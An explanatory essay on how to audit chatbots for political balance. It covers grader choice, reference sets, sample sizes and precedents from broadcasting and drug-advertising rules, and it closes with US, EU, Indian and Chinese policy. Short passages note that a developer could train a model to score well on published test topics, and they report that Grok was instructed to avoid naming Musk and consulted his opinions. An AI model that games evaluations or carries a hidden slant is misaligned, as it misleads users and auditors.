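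In an appendix covering 250 prompts, Anthropic found that the Claude and GPT-5 graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. The graders applied somewhat different standards of even-handedness, and more data would not settle which standard was right.

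The choice of grader can greatly affect results. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how the wording of a question affects a model's political stance, one rate for free-text answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the grader.

Agreement is highest on simple tasks. When Schaul repeated his questions, he had a small OpenAI model classify the answers, and it matched a reporter's classifications in 98% of cases. Spotting a left-leaning argument is easier than deciding whether two essays are equally good, but it's a cruder measure of balance. Anthropic, which faced the same trade-off when designing its score, notes that comparing only the length of two answers would miss slanted wording, while nearly every model would fail if the score checked too many details.

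Developers also graded their own products, and a Claude grader could conceivably score Claude's answers too highly. The published results are somewhat reassuring because the Claude grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than Claude. But they can't rule out a subtler bias, such as a preference for the structure and tone that Anthropic trains into its models.

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, so planting known faults would be a better check of validity. A researcher could take answers that people on both sides accept as fair, delete one important fact from each, and see how often the grader notices. The researcher could also test whether answers with better scores leave readers closer to what they would believe after studying the full evidence.

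### Omissions and the reference set

A grader has to use its own knowledge to identify what an answer leaves out. In the earlier example, the grader would have to know about the seven good painkiller trials that the answer omitted.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives its judge models a catalogue of 38 manipulation techniques in seven categories, the first of which is the selection of information. Each entry notes which side the technique favours when a model applies it to only one of two paired answers. The catalogue helps a judge detect that one answer cites studies and the other only anecdotes, but not that both omit a fact the judge hasn't learned.

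A reference set would fill this gap. It is a list, written in advance, of the considerations an answer should cover. For the painkiller, the list would include all ten trials, so the grader would notice any that the answer omitted. For questions like this, an auditor can build the list from trial registries and systematic reviews.

To audit an answer about assisted dying, somebody has to list the arguments it should cover, and the choice of arguments can decide the result. Suppose an answer gives three arguments for legalisation and three against. If the reference list has four arguments on each side, the answer covers 75% of each. If opponents persuade the auditor to list eight of theirs, the same answer covers 75% of one side and 38% of the other. The opponents might be right that the first list was too short, or they might have split the same four arguments into eight.

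The auditor could ask each side for a limited number of arguments, ranked by importance, and fail any answer that leaves out one near the top of either list. The limit gives each side less reason to split one argument into several, though the auditor still has to choose who speaks for each side.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun its test, which makes its claims easier to verify. But a developer could train a model to do well on exactly those topics. To reduce this risk, an auditor could publish the method and last year's reference sets while keeping this year's questions private, as examination boards do.

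A chatbot that searches the web starts selecting information before it writes anything. In Convovo's study, ChatGPT more often searched for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, while Grok was more likely to search for both. ChatGPT also searched more for positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for positions on immigration, taxes and crime. An answer might summarise the search results fairly and still be one-sided because of what the chatbot looked up, so an auditor would need the search terms and sources as well as the answers. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation.

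### Long conversations and personal answers

Anthropic's political test covers only single answers to short requests. The company's 2026 system cards also include long conversations about elections, but these test for misuse, not whether the model treats political positions fairly over a long discussion. For Opus 5, simulated users in 120 conversations pushed the model over several messages towards things like voter targeting or faking officials' voices.

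Small slants can add up over a conversation. Suppose each answer contains one new fact that divides the odds of a claim by 1.2. One such answer lowers a trusting reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 45%, which few graders would notice. Ten of them lower it to 14%. An auditor who scored each answer separately could pass all ten, so auditors have to score the whole conversation as one selection of facts.

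Chatbots can also adapt their answers to the person asking. *Framing the Narrative* found that demographic information about a user shifted models' stances, as did loaded terms and political assumptions in the question. All the models that Adas and colleagues tested followed the user's explicit framing much more often than the 50% baseline, Gemini most often and Claude least. Implicit framing had no significant effect on several models. Gemini does best on Schaul's plain questions, so a model can do well with neutral users and still follow the framing of opinionated ones.

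A chatbot that matched each user's politics would look balanced on average. Schaul switched personalisation off, which was sensible for comparing models but prevented him from detecting this. An auditor could detect it by creating test accounts with different histories, asking the chatbot the same questions from each account and comparing the answers. But real users' histories are longer and stranger than any test account's, and examining them would raise privacy problems.

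### How many answers a small tilt takes

An auditor may also miss a slant because it is small. Suppose a grader labels each answer as leaning towards one side or the other, and a neutral model's answers would lean each way 50% of the time. The auditor wants a 5% significance level, meaning at most a 5% chance of flagging a neutral model as slanted, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a slanted model.

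If *d* is the distance from 50% that the auditor wants to detect, the number of independent answers required is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.25 is the variance of a fifty-fifty outcome (0.5 × 0.5). For a model that leans one way in 53% of its answers, *d* is 0.03 and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 2,180.

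| Share of answers that lean one way | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 195 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 53% | About 2,180 |
| 51% | About 19,600 |

Detecting a tilt half as far from an even split takes four times as many answers. With 30 questions, the number Westwood and colleagues used, an auditor could reliably detect only a lean of about 75% or more. That is enough to catch a model that gives left-leaning answers 80% of the time, but the auditor would usually miss a 60% lean.

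Repeating the same questions adds little information when the answers are stable. Schaul asked each question five times and found the answers fairly stable. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.9, then 150 answers to 30 questions contain about as much information as 33 independent answers. The Swedish researchers' 148,000 texts likewise cover only 107 issues, which limits what the researchers can conclude about politics in general.

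The formula also applies to each topic separately. An auditor needs about 2,180 answers to detect a 53% lean on immigration, so testing 100 topics would take 218,000. At the 5% significance level, those 100 tests would also wrongly flag about five topics even if the model were perfectly neutral. Avoiding this with a stricter level of 0.05% would take about 5,200 answers per topic. The Decoder suspects that somebody deliberately adjusted Grok's position on trans rights, where its answer was wholly right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's own view. A developer who wanted to steer people on one subject would produce this kind of pattern, and averaging over many topics would dilute it.

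Labeling answers accurately is harder than generating them, since models can write thousands cheaply. If a grader mislabels 10% of answers at random, a true lean of 53% looks like 52.4%, and detecting it takes about 3,400 answers instead of 2,180. Systematic error is worse because a larger sample doesn't correct it. If a grader labels 53% of a neutral model's answers as left-leaning, the audit will show a slant that doesn't exist, and more answers will only make the auditor more confident in it. Humans could check the labels, but at three minutes each, 2,180 answers would take about 109 hours.

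A 53% lean can be worth measuring even though it would make little difference to any one person. If ten million people ask a chatbot about a referendum, 5.3 million will get an answer that leans one way and 4.7 million an answer that leans the other, a difference of 600,000. The formula takes 50% as the neutral point, which, like the target score of zero discussed earlier, doesn't suit every set of questions.

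### The parts of an auditable rule

A promise to be balanced, like those developers have published, is too vague to audit. An auditable rule needs at least six parts, most of which require both technical work and value judgments.

| Part | Technical work | Value choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Record the model version, its instructions, and whether search and memory are on | Which products and questions the rule covers |
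| Sides | Survey opinion and group similar views | How large or important a view must be to count |
| Reference set | Find the evidence and check that the list is complete | Which moral arguments belong on it, and how much each matters |
| Threshold | Calculate error rates and sample sizes | How much slant to tolerate, and who bears the burden of proof |
| Sampling | Draw questions at random and allow for repeated ones | Whether common questions or consequential ones count for more |
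| Appeal | Rerun the test with new answers and another grader | Who may appeal, and who decides |

A small audit favours the developer if a model passes unless the auditor finds a statistically significant lean. Under this rule, a model that leans one way 65% of the time would pass an audit of 30 answers about two times in three. If the developer instead bears the burden of proof and has to show that any lean is below a limit, a small audit makes passing harder, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one.

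A rule should specify which version of a model it covers, because Convovo got a candidate's name from one version of a model and a refusal from another. A rule about what the public reads should apply to the consumer product, with its normal instructions and search switched on. A rule that also covered businesses building on the model would need separate tests, because those businesses' instructions can change the answers.

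Developers should be able to appeal, and so should people who think the auditor has left their side out. If a developer claims that the grader misread its answers, a fresh sample and a panel of human readers can largely settle the dispute. More data won't help when disability campaigners say that the reference set on assisted dying omits their main objection. Somebody has to decide whether the objection belongs in the set. That person shouldn't work for the developer and should have to publish the reasons for the decision.

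## Balance rules in law, broadcasting and medicine

For decades, officials have judged whether a programme or an advertisement left out something important. Their experience is the best evidence of what happens when a government enforces balance, and it is more encouraging in medicine than in politics.

### The Fairness Doctrine

In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, adopted what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. Stations had to give reasonable time to controversial issues of public importance and include contrasting views in their coverage. They did not have to give each side equal time, and they could present opposing views in a separate programme. They also chose which opposing views to include and who would present them.

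The FCC relied on complaints, which had to name the programme and the issue and give grounds for thinking that the station had neglected the other side in its programming as a whole. Few listeners could do that, because they would have needed to know what the station broadcast on all the other days. The FCC received thousands of complaints a year in the 1970s and dismissed nearly all of them.

Even defining the issue could be difficult. In 1972 NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, a documentary about workers who had lost pensions they were counting on. The FCC decided that the film gave a one-sided view of private pensions in general. NBC replied that the film was about the failure of some pension plans, and nobody disputed that some had failed. In 1974 an appeals court sided with NBC because it thought the FCC should defer to a broadcaster's reasonable view of what its programme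 was about. A regulator that defers this much will rarely find a breach, but officials who don't have to defer can find one by redefining a programme's subject.

The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*. A Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and then refused him free time to reply. The Court ruled for Cook without dissent, mainly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could require licence holders to share. Broadcasters warned that they would avoid controversy if it meant giving away airtime. The Court called this speculative and said it could reconsider if experience proved them right.

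Some of the complaints were part of a political campaign. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in 1976 that people working for the Democratic Party had used the doctrine against right-wing radio stations in the 1960s. A former Kennedy official told him that they aimed to make the challenges so expensive that the stations would give up.

### Did the doctrine chill speech?

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the broadcasters had been right. It cited dozens of incidents in which stations said they had dropped programmes or advertisements for fear of complaints. A station that broadcast something controversial might have to give away airtime and pay lawyers, but avoiding controversy carried almost no risk. In theory, avoidance broke the doctrine's other requirement, to cover controversial issues, but the FCC found a breach of that requirement only once, in 1976, when a West Virginia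 station had ignored strip mining.

President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into law, and the FCC abandoned it in 1987.

Critics of the 1985 finding pointed out that much of the evidence came from broadcasters who wanted the rule gone, and that nobody had counted the opposing views that stations broadcast because of it. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa offered better evidence in 1997, finding that news and talk formats had spread rapidly on American radio after 1987. But music was moving from AM to FM in those years, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap, so AM stations would probably have turned to talk anyway. More talk also doesn't mean more contrasting views, because a station that replaces music with three hours of one host's opinions covers controversial issues more without becoming more balanced.

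The doctrine probably did deter some programmes, though nobody knows how many. There is even less evidence on whether it left listeners better informed.

Cigarettes are the exception. In 1967 the FCC decided that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Health groups made their own advertisements, and American cigarette consumption per adult fell every year until 1970, even though cigarette advertisements far outnumbered theirs. Congress took cigarette advertisements off the air at the start of 1971. Most of the anti-smoking ones disappeared with them, and consumption rose again for a while. Taxes and health news were also changing, so the decline can't all be attributed to the broadcasts. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a counterargument duty can work when one side has much better evidence and its own advocates make the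 case.

### Due impartiality in Britain

British broadcasters must cover news, politics and current public policy with "due impartiality". The regulator, Ofcom, explains that "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. This standard is closer to proportional balance than to equal balance. Ofcom's code does not require equal time or a hearing for every argument, but on major political matters broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in one programme or across a linked series.

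Ofcom investigates by watching the recording and publishes its reasoning. It can fine a broadcaster or revoke its licence. In 2019 it fined RT, a channel funded by the Russian state, £200,000 for seven programmes, most of them about the war in Syria or the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. In 2024 it fined GB News £100,000 for an hour in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered questions from an audience. Ofcom found that neither the audience nor the presenter had challenged him much, and that the programme contained too little of the opposing case. It did not object to the format.

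Inviting the other side can also lead a broadcaster to break the rules. In 2017 a BBC radio programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and a critic of climate policy, who claimed that the world had not warmed over the previous decade. The presenter did not challenge the claim, and Ofcom found that the BBC had broken its duty of accuracy.

The scope of the rules is still disputed. In 2025 the High Court quashed two decisions against GB News because Ofcom had applied a rule for news programmes to a current-affairs show.

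The effects of due impartiality are hard to measure because British television has worked under some version of it since the 1950s, leaving nothing to compare it with. Surveys find that people trust television news more than newspapers, but there could be many reasons for that. Researchers at Cardiff University reported in 2013 that the BBC's coverage of immigration and the European Union relied heavily on politicians from the two largest parties. A broadcaster can be fair to both parties and still leave out views that neither holds.

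### Fair balance in drug advertising

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires prescription drug advertisements to strike a "fair balance" between information about the drug's effectiveness and information about its side effects and who should not take it. The risks must be about as prominent and readable as the benefits. Television advertisements must also include a "major statement" of the main risks. A rule that took effect in 2024 requires companies to present this statement in speech and on-screen text at the same time, without distracting sounds or images.

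Drug companies send the FDA copies of their advertisements when they first use them. Reviewers can check each one against a reference set, the drug's approved label, which sets out its uses, warnings and trial results. But enforcement depends on effort, and the FDA sent very few warnings in the years before it announced a crackdown in September 2025.

An advertisement can follow the rule and still mislead, because a more complete list of side effects can leave a less accurate impression. Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found in 2017 that people judged drugs to be less dangerous when an advertisement listed minor side effects alongside serious ones. People seem to average the side effects, so adding dry mouth to heart attack and stroke makes the whole list less alarming.

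Clear figures help people more than small print does. In a trial published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. Some participants saw the usual page of small print, and others saw a "drug facts box", a table giving the chance of each benefit and side effect. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of those who saw the box chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of the others.

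### Standards for patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that helps someone choose between treatments. An international group of researchers, doctors and patients published standards for these aids in 2006 and later added minimum requirements. An aid has to describe the condition, the decision and the options, including the benefits and harms of each option. It must show positive and negative features in equal detail, for instance by using the same typeface and kind of statistics for both. It should also cite its evidence and disclose who paid for it.

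A decision aid can describe benefits and harms in equal detail without making the two lists equally long or equally weighty. If a treatment has one benefit and five harms, the aid gives six entries, all presented in the same way, with probabilities to show how much each one matters.

Washington State certifies decision aids using criteria based on these standards, and its reviewers can check the whole text before any patient sees it. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants found that decision aids raised people's knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale and made them considerably more likely to judge the risks accurately. Most of the trials compared an aid with ordinary care, so they show that good information helps but can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of giving people more information.

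### Why medicine is easier to police

| Rule | What the inspector compares it with | Typical dispute | Evidence of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Doctrine | The station's other programmes | What the issue was, and which views count | Weak and contested, except on cigarettes |
| Due impartiality | Ofcom's judgement of significant views | Whether opposing views got due weight | Little, with no comparison group |
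| Fair balance | The approved label | Whether a risk was prominent enough | Experiments showing some failures |
| Decision aid standards | The known options, with trial results | Which outcomes to include | Many randomised trials |

The medical rules start from a list of risks compiled by someone other than the advertiser, so a drug company can't define the subject of its advertisement to exclude strokes if strokes are on the label. Regulators can also measure whether readers got the right impression by asking them how likely a side effect is and comparing their answers with the trial results. And patients broadly agree that they want to get better without being harmed.

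Politics has no approved label, and the two sides would fight over any official list of arguments.

A regulator could therefore apply something like fair balance to chatbots' answers about medicines fairly soon. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the regulator would have to sample them, for example by asking about the painkiller in a hundred different ways and checking each answer against the label. The same approach would suit the factual parts of some political questions, such as who qualifies for assisted dying in Oregon, but not whether the law is a good one.

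### What American agencies may buy

The American government has nonetheless begun with politics. Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private marketplace but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

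Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the order's two principles into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-26-04. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

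The second principle mainly concerns the developer's intent. It covers a developer who trains a model to argue against higher taxes, but not one whose model picked up the same slant from its training text. The exception is also broad, since a model may write a one-sided essay if a user asks for one, and a developer may build in a political judgment that the user can easily see.

Neither principle requires a model to give counterarguments. The closest requirement is the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. A model that described only the two bad painkiller trials would arguably breach that duty, because the full evidence is contradictory, but it might comply by adding a sentence saying that results have varied.

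Vought gives agencies no test and no pass mark. They have to ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- resources that help users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may ask for more information, such as the instructions a developer gives its model and the results of bias evaluations like paired-prompt tests. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Contracts must make the requirements material to payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

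These requirements do not cover national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there too. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget office decides otherwise.

A vendor could supply all four documents without anyone learning what its model tends to leave out. The documents would help an agency find a declared policy of slanting answers, but probably not an undocumented slant.

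### The Energy Department's stricter clause

The Department of Energy went further in May 2026, when its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave contracting officers a clause to put in contracts where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, it excludes management and operating contracts, which the department uses to run most of its national laboratories.

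The clause covers what the system does as well as what its developer intended. An AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Contractors must test for ideological bias on questions that the government defines or approves, using paired prompts where feasible. They must recheck compliance each year and provide a summary if asked.

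If the department finds material and systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it at no extra cost. A contractor that still fails to comply may lose payment, have parts of its system suspended, or be terminated.

This is much closer to an auditable rule, but the clause doesn't define how large a lean is material, and the contractor need only provide results "upon request". It also forbids disadvantaging any "viewpoint", with no exception for mistaken ones. Under a literal reading, a system that says vaccines do not cause autism has disadvantaged the viewpoint that they do. The clause separately requires accuracy, which supports that answer, and a sensible official would put accuracy first. But a contractor worried about its payments might prefer a vaguer answer, which would be false balance.

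### Undisclosed steering as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply that ban to companies that secretly steer their models, including models sold to the public. A second executive order, issued in December 2025, had told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

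The argument, as Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* and Inside Privacy (2026) describe it, has three steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, through advertising and by selling their systems as tools for solving problems, that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim at accuracy.
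3. A company that deliberately designs a system to pursue some other objective, without making this clear, is likely to deceive them.

Ordinary mistakes are exempt, and so are deliberate departures from accuracy that the company discloses prominently. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a line in the terms of service is not enough, and the more a company's approach would surprise users, the more visible and persistent the notice must be.

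Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as accurate but trains it to leave out trials with favorable results for painkillers, because it wants fewer people to take painkillers. On the FTC's theory, this is probably deception, even though every sentence the chatbot writes is true. If the chatbot leaves out the trials only because they were missing from its training text, this probably isn't deception. The company could keep the slant if it told every user about it clearly enough.

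The three American rules treat a political slant like this:

| Where the slant comes from | M-26-04 | Energy Department clause | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, with no intention | Probably allowed | Barred if systematic | Probably allowed |
| A deliberate and hidden choice | Barred | Barred | Probably deceptive |
| A deliberate choice that users can see | Allowed | Barred unless the user asked for it | Allowed if prominent enough |

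The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on the statement and accepted them until July 31, 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as proposed. Even a final version would only describe how the agency interprets existing law, and a court could disagree.

### Protecting users from a slant they can't see

The best argument for the FTC's approach is that users can't protect themselves. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, cites a Pew finding that people click on the sources in an AI search summary only 1% of the time. Users also rarely know what a model learned from, so they have no practical way to correct for a hidden influence.

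The think tank wants the agency to go further and require a label when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. It compares this to the existing rule that people who endorse a product must disclose their connections to its seller. Such a label would not require anyone to decide whether the material was true. But it wouldn't help with most selective steering, because a chatbot can build a slanted answer entirely from respectable sources.

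Another advantage of a rule about hidden aims is that the FTC can demand internal documents. If a company has told its staff to make a model discourage support for a tax, an investigator can find that instruction without defining a balanced answer about the tax.

### The state as judge of accuracy

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the statement. So do Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group. Their joint comment (2026) makes the fullest constitutional argument.

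It first argues that developers' choices shape every model from the start. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* makes the same objection, describing an AI system as consisting entirely of "design choices". The FTC therefore can't treat accuracy as a natural state that a developer later disturbs.

This is right about models, and it is a serious problem for any rule that requires officials to recognise an undistorted answer. It is less of a problem for a rule that compares what a company told its customers with what it secretly trained the model to do, because that comparison doesn't need a neutral starting point.

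EFF and its allies then argue that these design choices are a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to show as protected expression, and said the government may not decide "the right balance of private expression". The comment describes a hypothetical that most Americans would find outrageous, in which an agency tells newspapers that they promised to report the truth and must therefore change their editing or print a prominent warning about their ideology.

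The comparison with newspapers is strong but not conclusive. The public can inspect what a newspaper prints, but a chatbot writes to each person privately. American courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was speech.

Another objection concerns viewpoint, because an official must examine what a model wrote to apply an accuracy standard, and the FTC's examples come from one side of politics. They include a developer correcting supposed "historical injustices" and a company pursuing "so-called 'equity'". The order on federal purchasing likewise singles out critical race theory and "transgenderism", among other ideas. EFF and its allies add that a later Commission could use the same power against models' answers on climate science or vaccines, and that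 they would oppose that too.

The New Republic (2026) makes the political version of this complaint. The proposal mentions Elon Musk's company xAI only in a footnote about marketing, which quotes the company's description of Grok as "truth-seeking". Yet in 2025 reporters found that Grok had been instructed not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation, and that a new version had searched for his opinions before answering questions on immigration. The magazine argues that if any company has hidden its slant, xAI has. The omission doesn't prove that the FTC would enforce the rule unfairly. But Democrats used the Fairness Doctrine against conservative radio, so it would be naive to expect any party not to use such a power.

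Conservatives have also had doubts. City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, shares the concern that models lean left. But early in Trump's second term it warned that neutrality has no universal definition and that Musk's closeness to the administration would create an apparent conflict of interest. It preferred transparency and regular audits by independent organisations.

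### What the two sides agree on

EFF and its allies accept that the FTC may act against false claims about a product, as it did when a company exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector. If a developer promised to show users every side and secretly trained its model not to, both camps could support a case against it. They disagree about whether selling a chatbot implies such a promise. The joint comment points out that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect, and that companies advertise different things. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, also thinks that inferring this promise departs from the FTC's established policy on deception, though he approves of the exemption for technical mistakes.

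Both camps also favour some disclosure. American courts usually allow the government to make companies publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. EFF and its allies think this could cover a model's training sources and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. They object to making a company announce that it has put ideology before accuracy, because they see that as a confession rather than a factual disclosure. They would wait before requiring scores on bias tests, since researchers still doubt that many benchmarks measure what they are meant to.

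Publishing system prompts would take little effort and would expose a business that told its chatbot to argue against affirmative action. But it would not reveal a preference the developer had trained into the model.

The FTC argues that Section 5 overrides state laws that would force a company to deceive its customers, and gives Colorado's law on AI discrimination as its example. Sayyed replies that the disclosure exemption undermines this argument, because if a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them what it has done, it can obey both Colorado's law and Section 5.

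A law requiring private chatbots to give counterarguments would face a harder test than any of these proposals, because it would dictate content. *Red Lion* is still good law, but it depended on the shortage of broadcast frequencies, which chatbots don't need. But EFF and its allies accept that the government may generally choose what speech it buys, so an agency could probably use its own contracts to require chatbots to give counterarguments.

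### Rules outside the United States

No major jurisdiction appears to require chatbots to present both sides. Britain's impartiality rules bind a licensed broadcaster even if a chatbot writes the script, but they do not apply to ChatGPT. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban could cover an extreme case of steering people with selected facts, but it is very unlikely to cover a slanted answer about tax. A voluntary EU code for developers of the most capable models lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess.

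India came closer to a neutrality duty in March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The government advised companies to make sure their models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections, but it did not define bias.

China has the most precise rules on political answers. Its 2023 regulations require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard issued in 2024 sets out tests for compliance. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. An inspector could apply these thresholds quickly because the government has already decided which answers are right.
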